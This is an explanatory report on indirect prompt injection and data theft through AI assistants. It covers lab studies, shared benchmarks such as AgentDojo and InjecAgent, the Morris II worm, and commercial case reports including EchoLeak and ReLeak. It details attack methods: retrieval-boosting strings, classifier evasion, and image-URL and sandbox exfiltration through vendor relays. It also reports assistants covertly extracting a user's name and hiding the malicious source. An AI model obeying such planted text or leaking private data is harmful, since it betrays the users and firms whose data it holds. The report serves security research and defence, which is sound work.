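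In one test, the hidden text instructed Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. A researcher playing a journalist began by asking about the weather. Bing Chat asked about the user's plans and work, then whether the user published under a pen name. Once it had the name, it put it in a link and urged the user to follow the link to a secret online community. At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but similar text worked when it came from a web page.

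The mock assistants could also forward a planted message to other people's assistants and fetch new instructions from a simulated attacker's server. One assistant saved part of the planted text in its notes. After the researchers reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which compromised it again.

Greshake and colleagues showed that many forms of indirect injection were possible, but did not measure how often each worked. At least one was unreliable. Text hidden in a software package could influence the suggestions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but the effect was much weaker inside a large program. Attacks stored in an assistant's memory are still hard to measure. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found several on attacks that carry over from one session to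 the next, but no benchmark that tests them.

### A secret, four tools and fourteen attacks

Evertz and colleagues used a planted email to steal a password from Google Drive. The attack worked in 198 of 200 runs, although the assistant had instructions to keep passwords secret. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the user asked for exactly the email that contained the attack and the attacker knew the name of the file.

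Their main experiment tested ten assistants, built from six open models and from versions of four of those models that their developers had trained further to use tools. Each assistant had email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage, filled with 64 invented entries and one secret. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack and 20 combinations of locations for the attack and the secret, with 100 attempts per combination.

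Every assistant leaked the secret at least sometimes. A plain demand for it worked 1–7% of the time on most of them and 39% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B. The 14 attacks raised the rate by a factor of 1.3 (Llama 3.1 70B) to 8 (Google's Gemma 2 27B). These factors may understate the difference, because all the tools contained the secret during the plain demand, but only one did during the attacks. Additional defences reduced the leaks but did not stop them.

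To find the cause, Evertz and colleagues first tested models without tools, putting the secret in the system prompt. They then gave the models a tool that contained the secret, and the attack included an instruction to fetch it. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | Leaks with no tools | Leaks with one tool |
|---|---|---|
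| Llama 3.2 1B | – | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.4% | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | – | 30.3% |

The two Llama 3.1 models leaked the secret under attack, but never when the researchers asked harmless questions, such as whether the models liked pineapple on pizza.

Evertz and colleagues conclude that tools make leaks more likely, and suspect that developers train models to be safe and to use tools in separate steps that don't fit together well. But the comparison also moves the secret away from the instruction that protects it, and replaces a request to reveal something with a request to fetch a file, which these models have learned to do. The rise from 22.4% to 63.0% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of tools. In both tests, the attack was in the user's own message, so the figures describe an attack by the employee better than one by the stranger.

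The larger Llama leaked more in every comparison, partly because it understood more complicated attacks. One attack imitated the markers that separate the parts of a conversation, and it succeeded 27 times as often on the 70B model as on the 8B model. Larger models are also better at using tools, including when they carry out an attack. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 70B leaked nearly eight times as often as Llama 3.2 1B, but the 1B model often failed because it couldn't use its tools properly. When the theft required only one tool, the 1B model leaked half the time.

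Model size doesn't fully explain the differences in leak rates, since Qwen 2.5 72B leaked less than half as often as the slightly smaller Llama. The choice of attack also matters. Llama 3.1 8B leaked the password in 99 of 100 runs of the email example, but only 20.3% of the time across the 14 attacks in the one-tool test. That average includes weak attacks that a real attacker would drop. All the models date from 2024, and none was among the strongest commercial models at the time.

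### Hijacking a tool or its details

In the Google Drive example, the user's request needed only a tool for reading email, but the attack made the assistant also search for a file and send a message. This is a *tool hijack*, in which the attacker's goal requires a tool that the user's task does not. In an *argument hijack*, the assistant uses only the tools the user's task needs, but planted text changes the arguments, which are the details the assistant fills in when it calls a tool. He and colleagues call the first a control-flow attack and the second a data-flow attack.

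Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find the hotel spending limit in the travel policy and email it to a colleague. A sentence planted in the policy might make the assistant send the email to a different address or give the wrong limit. In either case, the assistant would still run one search and send one email, as the request required.

He and colleagues consider argument hijacks harder to prevent than tool hijacks. If an employee wants only a summary, the software can withhold the email-sending tool, and a tool hijack that depends on it will fail. But an argument hijack exploits a tool that the task requires, so the software can't withhold that tool.

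Some attacks need no tool call. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of its search results, and a planted email could similarly make an assistant misreport the morning's mail. A test that checks only tool calls would miss these attacks.

### Getting the assistant to find the email

An attack is easier when the user asks for the latest email, because the assistant is certain to read it. If the user asks how to claim travel expenses, the assistant may search thousands of messages and read only a few, so a planted email has no effect unless the search selects it.

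Many assistants search by meaning. A separate program, an embedding model, turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software compares the list for the question, u, with the list for each email, v:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This score, the cosine similarity, is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The assistant reads the emails with the highest scores.

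Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested how hard it is to get a malicious text selected by a search. They planted one such text at a time in 11 public collections, the largest containing 8.8 million documents, and checked whether it ranked among the top five results for a chosen question. A text containing only the attacker's instructions never did. They then used a program to find a string of about ten tokens that raised the text's score for the question. With this string in front, the text ranked in the top five almost every time in most of the collections.

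The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack was more likely to fail when many genuine documents closely matched the question. *Rag and Roll* (2024), an earlier study of document search, similarly reports that redundant harmless documents can make such attacks less effective. A firm with twenty emails about travel expenses is therefore a harder target on that subject than a firm with two.

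Ordinary planted emails can still be harmful. The text that the search never selected was a general order to give a fixed answer, unrelated to the questions. The stranger's email about a delivery would already score fairly well on a question about deliveries. Chang and colleagues also criticize tests in which the user asks for the latest email, because these avoid the search. But people do ask assistants to summarize new mail, and an attacker who waits for that request doesn't need the search to select the planted email.

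The attacker in this study needs to predict the user's question, at least roughly. Rewording the question afterwards lowered the selection rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections. The attacker also needs to know or guess the embedding model. A string built for one small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. The researchers did not test systems that also search for keywords or use a second program to re-rank the results.

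They then tested the whole attack on a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company whose emails became public after it collapsed. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask, and planted one email for each question. The table gives the success rates for their strongest method, which puts both the question and the special string in the planted email. The login keys in the last two rows are files that give access to other computers.

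| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Send a fraudulent link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run a program that steals login keys (one agent) | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same kind of program (several agents) | 80% | 36% |

When GPT-4o worked alone, it usually refused to run the program. In the version with several agents, one agent read the emails and another ran code. Chang and colleagues suggest that the second agent treated the program as a normal request from a trusted agent because it never saw the email or the user's question. Testing a model alone can therefore give misleading results for a system with several copies of it.

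The special string mattered less in this mailbox than in the public collections. For most goals, the search always selected an email that merely repeated the expected question. Both models were old by 2026, so the rates do not describe current assistants. The tests still show that an attack can succeed from start to finish even when the user asks an ordinary question and the assistant has to search for the answer.

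### Two shared test suites

Researchers who build their own assistants and attacks can't easily compare results, so many use a shared set of tests. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, created one of the best known. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and files, as well as a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals. Within each setting, the researchers paired every task with every goal:

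(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

After each run, a program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the attack achieved its goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model for this check because the planted text might fool it too. The suite also records whether the assistant completed the user's task, since an attack can disrupt that task even when it fails to achieve the attacker's goal. Under attack, most models' task completion rates fell by 10 to 25 percentage points.

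The main attack was a general message telling the assistant it had to do the attacker's task first. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. The paper also gives a success rate of under 25% against the best-performing agents. GPT-4o cannot be among these agents, and the figure probably refers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed the most tasks when not under attack.

The rate depended heavily on the situation. In the Slack workspace, where the attacker had written much of what the assistant read, GPT-4o obeyed 92% of the time. It never completed the goal that combined two unrelated jobs, booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal details. Attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing a security code.

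The attacker did not need to know much about the victim. Messages that correctly named both the user and the model succeeded 47.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for messages that named neither. Using a wrong name cut the rate to about 23%.

More capable models tended to be easier to attack because, as in the experiments by Evertz and colleagues, a weak model may obey the planted instruction but fail to carry it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo now has over 900 combinations and also runs the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests. This helps to distinguish models that resist an attack from models that can't carry out the task.

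In 17% of AgentDojo's original cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The other 83% require an extra tool, so AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attack can make the assistant use a tool that the user's task doesn't need. A good score is weaker evidence that the assistant would resist an attack that changes an address or amount.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler design, combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker's instructions to make 1,054 cases. The researchers gave the model a tool result that already contained the planted text and looked at what it did next. This isolates the model's reaction to the attack, but leaves out the search and most of the planning that a real task involves.

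GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 24% of cases when its tools were described in a prompt, while a version that OpenAI had trained to use tools followed it in about 7%. Adding a stock phrase telling the model to ignore everything else raised the prompted version's rate to 47%. The same phrase lowered the rate for Anthropic's Claude 2 from 11% to 3%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognise.

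InjecAgent also splits theft into two stages, fetching the private data and sending it to the attacker. The prompted GPT-4 fetched the data in 33% of the theft cases and, once it had the data, sent it 98% of the time. The version trained to use tools fetched the data in only 10% of cases but then always sent it. When an attack failed, it almost always failed before the model opened the private data. If the office assistant behaved the same way, the file search would be the last good chance to protect the door code.

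### Old tests and new attacks

Developers can train a model against publicly known attacks, so its score on a fixed set of attacks may improve more than its security. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the US government's CAISI measured this difference in January 2025 by testing an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

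The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time on AgentDojo's office tasks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the user tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had not designed them for those.

The model had not changed, so the first result mainly showed that it could resist familiar attacks. The second result showed what skilled testers could achieve with access to the model and time to practise. A stranger sending one untested email would probably do worse, but could reuse a published attack.

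CAISI also compared five attack goals of varying seriousness. The mildest was to send a harmless email to an outsider, and the most elaborate was to send out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by goal. The assistant often downloaded and ran a malicious program, while large-scale file theft succeeded much less often. A firm that looked only at the average would underestimate the danger from the malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

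When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to nearly 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success. The smaller rise suggests that repetition helps much more with some goals than with others.

By 2026 the strongest models resisted most attacks in the benchmark that Schneier reported, but resistance varies among current models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models from six providers and found substantial differences in behaviour. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than leading American ones, including to attacks that made them send fraudulent emails or give away login details.

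GPT-5's failures against emails from the LLMail-Inject contest showed that a very low attack success rate on a fixed test suite can be misleading. Results from attacks that testers have revised against a current assistant's model are much better evidence of its security than its score on AgentDojo's original messages.

### Email that spreads itself

An assistant that reads and writes email could pass an attack on to other assistants. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with their mock assistant, and Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) studied it in more detail in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. The email they planted got a model to copy the attack into the messages it wrote, and also to send spam or steal personal data. They called the attack Morris II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

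According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the updated study used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five emails written by a compromised assistant compromised a new assistant. At that rate, each compromised assistant would have to write more than five such emails, on average, for the attack to keep growing. Growth would also depend on how many people use similar assistants, since an email to anyone else would not spread the attack.

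The victim doesn't have to click anything for the attack to work, but the software must store the incoming email, retrieve it later and use it to write a new one. Chang and colleagues doubt that the original version would often complete these steps. Cohen and colleagues had added harmless company descriptions to help the search select their emails, but this almost never worked when Chang's team tried it.

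When Chang and colleagues used their own method to get the malicious text selected, GPT-4o-mini copied the self-spreading instructions into its emails 64% of the time. GPT-4o did so 18% of the time, although it included the attacker's fraudulent link in 84% of cases. They think GPT-4o was more cautious about openly harmful text, such as the word "worm". *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a complete self-spreading attack among agents in a production-scale system. The evidence from Cohen and colleagues comes from a controlled experiment, not a worm on public email.

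## Case reports of data theft from commercial assistants

Most of the assistants in those experiments were mock-ups, but since 2023 security researchers have found that a stranger's text can also make commercial products from OpenAI, Google, Slack and Microsoft leak private data. These products should be harder to attack than mock-ups, because the vendor puts filters and other safeguards around the model and outsiders can't inspect most of them. The researchers usually attack their own test accounts, report the flaw to the vendor privately, and publish after the vendor has had time to respond.

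These case reports don't show how often an attack would work, because researchers describe the email that succeeded and seldom count the ones that failed. Researchers also rarely write about products that resisted their attacks. Many work for firms that sell protection, and these firms have a reason to choose alarming cases. The company behind the best-known report, on a flaw called EchoLeak, used the report to recommend its own safeguards. However, the assistants' vendors confirmed most of the flaws described here.

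Collecting more reports doesn't remove this bias. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 prominent studies and incidents. It divides an attack into seven stages, including getting text into the model's context, storing instructions for later and spreading to other systems. Early attacks involved three of the stages, and recent ones involved five. The paper reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in its abstract, but at least 15 in its introduction. Neither figure is a success rate, since the researchers chose the cases for their prominence.

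### Four early demonstrations

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked ChatGPT through plug-ins, add-ons that connected it to other companies' services. One plug-in read web pages and another had access to the user's email. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, text on the page made ChatGPT fetch an email and then request a second page, whose address contained the email's contents. Requesting a page sends its address to the server that hosts it, so a tool for reading the web can also send data out. OpenAI withdrew plug-ins in 2024.

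That September, Google connected its chatbot Bard to Gmail and Google Docs. Rehberger and two colleagues planted instructions in a shared document. When a user asked Bard about the document, the reply included an image whose address contained text from the conversation, and the browser requested that address automatically. Google allowed images only from approved sites, but these included a Google service where anyone can run small programs, and Rehberger used one to collect the data. Google fixed the flaw about a month after the report.

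In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor described an attack on Slack AI, which answers questions about a firm's messages. The attacker, who needed an account in the same workspace, posted instructions in a public channel. When an employee then asked Slack AI for a secret key stored in a private channel, the answer contained a link disguised as a request to log in again. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker. Slack released a patch and said it had no evidence that anyone had gained unauthorised access to customer data.

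The security company WithSecure had less success with Google's Gemini. In *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin*, Capitella reports that the chat ended with an error whenever the researchers tried to send data out through an image, and Gemini refused to produce links containing private data. They therefore relied on the user to send the data. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email made Gemini find a secret code in another message, disguise it, and present it as an activation code for a new version of Gemini. The theft succeeded only if the user believed this and submitted the code.

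WithSecure reported the problem on 19 May 2024. Google replied on 31 May that it would not fix the problem for now. Capitella accepts that Google had already blocked the most serious routes and that this one is difficult to stop. Checking web addresses doesn't help when a person passes on the data. By mid-2025 Google had added classifiers that detect planted instructions and notices telling users when a safeguard has been triggered.

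### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It closely resembles the office assistant with the door code because it can search the email, files and chats that an employee is allowed to open. In 2025 it could not send email on its own, so an attacker needed another way to get data out.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a vulnerability in Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found. Their attack needed a single email and was "zero-click", meaning that the victim only had to use Copilot as usual and never had to open the email.

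The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injections. Aim wrote the instructions as if they were for the employee who received the email and didn't mention Copilot or AI, and the classifier let the email through. Work emails are full of instructions to their readers, so a classifier that blocked every email with instructions would block much of the firm's mail.

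Copilot's search then had to retrieve the email. If the search compares texts by meaning, a short email will match only a narrow range of questions, so Aim wrote a long one that the search software would probably split into pieces. Each piece began with a common office topic, such as welcoming new staff or taking leave, and repeated the same instructions. When an employee asked about one of these topics, Copilot could retrieve the matching piece along with the firm's genuine documents. The topics served the same purpose as the specially computed string that Chang and colleagues used. Ravia says the method worked for various topics but gives no retrieval rate.

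Once the model had read the email, it followed the instruction to take the most sensitive information from its context and put it in a web address. The context included the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had just retrieved, and details such as the user's name. On this account, the attacker could not choose which file to steal, and would get the door code only if the employee's own questions had already brought it into the conversation.

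Getting the address out of Copilot took several steps:

1. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. Aim could now show the employee a working link, which still required a click.
2. The same gap existed for images, which load without a click.
3. The browser accepted images only from a list of approved sites, which did not include the attacker's. Aim looked for an approved site that would pass the request on.
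4. A service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files, would do this, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker. A service in Teams did it without any invitation. The browser asked Teams for the image, and Teams requested the address containing the stolen data from the attacker's server.

The email also gave Copilot a reason never to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

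The link filter and the list of approved sites are ordinary software, which treats the same input the same way every time. Once Aim had found a gap in either, every later attempt could use it. After that, chance affected only whether the search selected the email and whether the model followed the instructions in it. The four safeguards therefore can't be treated as independent, in which case only one attack in 10,000 would pass them all if each stopped nine in ten.

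Sources differ slightly on when Microsoft fixed the flaw. Aim reported it in January 2025. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and took five months overall. Reddy and Gujral date the fix to May. The online copy of Aim's report is dated 31 May, but Aim released its findings on 11 June, the day Microsoft published its own notice. Microsoft therefore finished the fix in May or early June, before the public heard of the flaw. Gruss attributed the delay, which was long for a flaw of this kind, partly to the flaw's novelty.

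Microsoft thanked Aim and told Goldman that it had updated its products before any customers were affected. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes a 14 June assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Victims would probably not have noticed a theft, but Microsoft was in a better position to look for one because any stolen data had to pass through its Teams service.

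INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry for EchoLeak in the Spanish government's catalogue, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Such scores reflect how much harm a successful attack could do and what the attack requires, not how often such attacks occur.

Rehberger's demonstration on Bard used prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in real use before EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call the first known case. Aim's claim is narrower and easier to defend, because earlier attacks generally needed the user to direct the assistant to the malicious text, or could extract only limited data. Willison (2025) writes that a dozen products had already shown the same basic pattern. He also sees no need for Aim's new term, "LLM scope violation", which describes outside text that makes a model use private data without the user's consent.

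### Attacks that need one click

A link in an answer is a weaker channel for stealing data than an image because the user has to click it. Links are also harder for a vendor to remove, since people expect an assistant to provide them.

In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Heinzelmann and Port of the security company ERNW describe testing Shortwave, an email program that adds an assistant to a Gmail account. After several more elaborate attempts failed, a simple, polite request to the assistant worked. They then made the request invisible to the human reader. In it, they asked the assistant to search the mailbox for a message from a particular sender and put the contents into a link that looked like a discount offer. If the user clicked the link, the message went to the attacker.

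Unlike Aim's attacker, this one could choose what to steal, because Shortwave's assistant would follow instructions in a planted email to run a new search. A password-reset message would be an obvious target. The victim did not need to ask about the malicious email, because pressing Shortwave's button for finding urgent mail made the assistant read many messages at once.

The researchers also planted a lasting instruction in the assistant's memory that made it advertise a security conference in every reply. They stole no data this way, but the user would have struggled to trace the advertisement to one old email.

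The same text could produce different outcomes on different runs, and the attack failed if Google classified the email as spam. ERNW reported the flaws on 22 July 2025, and by 14 August Shortwave had added safeguards. It now shows the user exactly what the assistant has saved to memory, and displays a warning with the full address before it opens a link.

Two attacks on Microsoft's assistants in 2026 began with a user's click. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes the January attack, which the security company Varonis discovered. When a user clicked a link in an email, the researchers could extract the user's name, location and details from past Copilot chats. The attack kept running after the user closed the chat. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

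The other, SearchLeak, became public in June. It exposed emails, files and one-time login codes through Copilot's search for businesses, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). Opening a link sent Copilot a search request written by the attacker, as if it were the employee's own question. An instruction hierarchy offers little protection in that case, because the text appeared to come from the user. The link also led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that look for suspicious addresses might not have caught it.

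### Gemini and the other apps on a phone

An assistant on a phone can open other apps, and each app may be able to send data. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile versions and on Google Assistant. They placed instructions in an email, a shared document or a meeting invitation. The attack began when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about emails, files or upcoming events.

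In some scenarios, the attack sent the user's emails out through the phone's web browser or used the browser to find the user's location. In another, it started a Zoom video call that let the attacker watch the user. Other attacks deleted calendar events, switched on a boiler or opened the windows in a researcher's flat, without stealing information. The researchers ran every test on their own accounts and recorded it on video.

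They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. The rating combines the possible harm with a "likelihood", which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3:

L = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + time + user interaction) / 6

A higher score means the attack is easier. Suppose an attack needs only a laptop (3), little skill (3), no special moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common question from the user (2). Its likelihood is 16/6, or about 2.7, which counts as "very likely". None of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the planted text. The rating therefore shows how easy the attack is to attempt, and an attack could count as "very likely" even if it nearly always failed at that step.

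Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them that August. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its reply, although the researchers had filmed the attacks. But it treated the report as a high priority. Before publication, it added more requests for the user's confirmation, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injections. The researchers estimate that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

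### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. The team's company, Aim Security, became part of the network security company Cato Networks in September 2025, and its researchers now work as Cato AI Labs. Cato describes the attacks in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026).

All three attacks begin like EchoLeak. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot retrieves it while answering an employee's ordinary work question. The employee doesn't open the email, click a link or approve anything. Copilot can access whatever the employee is allowed to see. The attacks differ in how they send the data out.

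In the first, Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server. This is the EchoLeak method with Bing in place of Teams. Bing was already among the approved image sites that Ravia listed in 2025, so closing the route through Teams had left another possible route. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak had also used a similar route, though only after a click.

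The second attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in the firm's online storage. The planted email made Copilot save a document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background and followed the link when they processed this one. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. An employee who watched Copilot's answer closely could not have seen the theft. A firm that monitored its own computers would probably have missed it too, since the request came from Microsoft's servers.

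The third attack was the most direct. Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that no network traffic could enter or leave, according to Microsoft's documentation. Cato's researchers broke this isolation, and a program that Copilot ran sent the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. According to Antipov, its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools can also use the sandbox, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

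Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the date of each fix, and the three dates match those in Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026):

| Route | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Code sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| Generated file | 11 November 2026 |
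| Image through Bing | 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft thus closed the sandbox within about seven weeks and took between twelve and sixteen weeks to fix the other two, compared with five months for EchoLeak. Microsoft again made the fixes on its own servers, and said in its notice that customers don't need to do anything.

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. This is weaker evidence than the statements about EchoLeak, because Cato cannot see Microsoft's records. The summary at the top of Faisal's article attributes the assurance to Microsoft, but the body attributes it to Cato.

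Cato's researchers found the flaws by directing AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. HouYi had automated a similar cycle in 2023 against much simpler applications. The reports on ReLeak don't give the number of attempts the agents needed, which would help show how strong Copilot's defences were. But they suggest that a determined attacker with similar agents could search for more flaws without a large team.

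Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato is a security company and has an interest in saying so, but the same team got past Microsoft's injection filters again after a year of changes. Two of the three new ways of getting data out depended on Copilot's ability to write files and run code.

### An assistant that sent the email

Most of these attacks are roundabout because the assistant could not email the data to the attacker. The theft is much simpler when the assistant has permission to send messages.

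At a security conference in August 2025, the company Zenity demonstrated data theft from a customer-service agent. It had built the agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants, and modelled it on an example Microsoft had publicised. The agent read each customer's email as it arrived, looked up the customer's details and sent a message to the right member of staff. Zenity emailed the agent as an outsider and got it to send back its internal customer list and records from the connected sales database.

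The email's arrival started the agent, so no employee had to ask it a question. The attacker also received the agent's replies and could use them to improve the next message, which a stranger attacking Copilot could not normally do. Microsoft blocked the attack after Zenity reported it. Zenity owned the agent and its data, so the demonstration harmed no real customers and can't show how many firms had given an agent the same combination of permissions.

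### Comparing the outgoing channels

The cases involve eight ways for data to leave. They differ most in what the victim has to do:

| Outgoing channel | What sends the data | What the victim does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email | The assistant's email tool | Nothing | Copilot Studio agent |
| Image in the answer | The browser, automatically | Asks a question | Bard, EchoLeak, ReLeak |
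| Generated file | The vendor's background software | Asks a question | ReLeak |
| Running code | A program in the sandbox | Asks a question | ReLeak |
| Request for a web page | The assistant's web tool | Asks about a page | ChatGPT plug-ins |
| Another app | The phone's browser or a video app | Asks about mail or meetings | Gemini, 2025 |
| Link in the answer | The browser, after a click | Clicks | Slack AI, Shortwave |
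| The user | A person | Believes a false message | Gemini, 2024 |

A vendor's own services relayed the data in several of these cases. Bard's safeguards allowed requests to a Google service, and Copilot's allowed requests to Teams and later Bing. A list of approved sites restricts only the first address the browser contacts. If a service at that address will fetch any other address on request, the list gives no protection, even though every site on it belongs to a company the user trusts. Large vendors have many such services, and the teams that run them may never have expected an AI assistant to write the addresses.

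Vendors can close a relay without users noticing, but they can't block links that way because people need them. Shortwave instead showed users the full address and let them decide whether to open it. This works best when the stolen data is readable in the address. If an attacker encodes the data, the user has to judge a long string of letters and digits that looks much like those in ordinary web links.

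## What has been seen of real attackers

Researchers attacking their own accounts found ReLeak and the other flaws in commercial assistants. It is harder to establish what criminals do. A planted instruction on a web page may be a joke, or a protest by a site owner who dislikes AI. An email that tells an assistant to change a supplier's bank details is an attempted fraud, but it may fail. To confirm a theft, someone must show that data was sent out because an assistant followed planted text.

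### Planted instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems, found on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

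The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected computers, bringing the total to 15,387. Most were copies, with 95% coming from 54 templates. People viewing the pages could not see 87% of the instructions. In the Common Crawl portion, the site's own operator had written 81% of them and only 2% were in visitors' comments, so few came from outsiders adding text to someone else's page.

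An instruction could have several aims, so the numbers below add up to more than the total:

| Aim | Instructions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers or endless text |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Don't reuse personal details or copyrighted text |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task for another |
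| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Recommend a product or write only praise |
| Obtaining data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, though most of it targets programs that copy web pages in bulk. A site owner who makes such a program return random numbers spoils someone's data collection but steals nothing. A small share of disruptive instructions are more harmful, including 157 that try to make an AI system run a command, such as one that deletes a database. Of the 13 instructions that sought data, nine asked for a system prompt and four for other secrets.

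The researchers tested 100 different instructions from the collection by asking 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Small models reached 8% in that format. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still obeyed it.

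The rate was 0.2% when the models received the server's raw response, partly because a quarter of those runs ended in errors. Many pages were too long for the models in that form. About half of the 15,387 instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page, which a model receives only as part of the raw response. Many planted instructions would therefore never reach an ordinary assistant, or would have little effect if they did.

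These runs tested only summaries. The models had no mailbox to search and no way to send anything, so the results don't show whether an assistant with those tools would have leaked a secret. The search also relied on stock phrases. The EchoLeak email addressed a human employee and never mentioned AI, so such a search would probably have missed it. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound, and note that a site could show its instructions only to AI agents and serve the archive a clean page.

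Google scanned several editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to make AI systems recommend a business, helpful notes for anyone summarizing the page, and traps for unwanted visitors, including a page that never finishes loading. Only a few instructions aimed to steal data, and the one Google shows was a site owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. The number of cases it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers.

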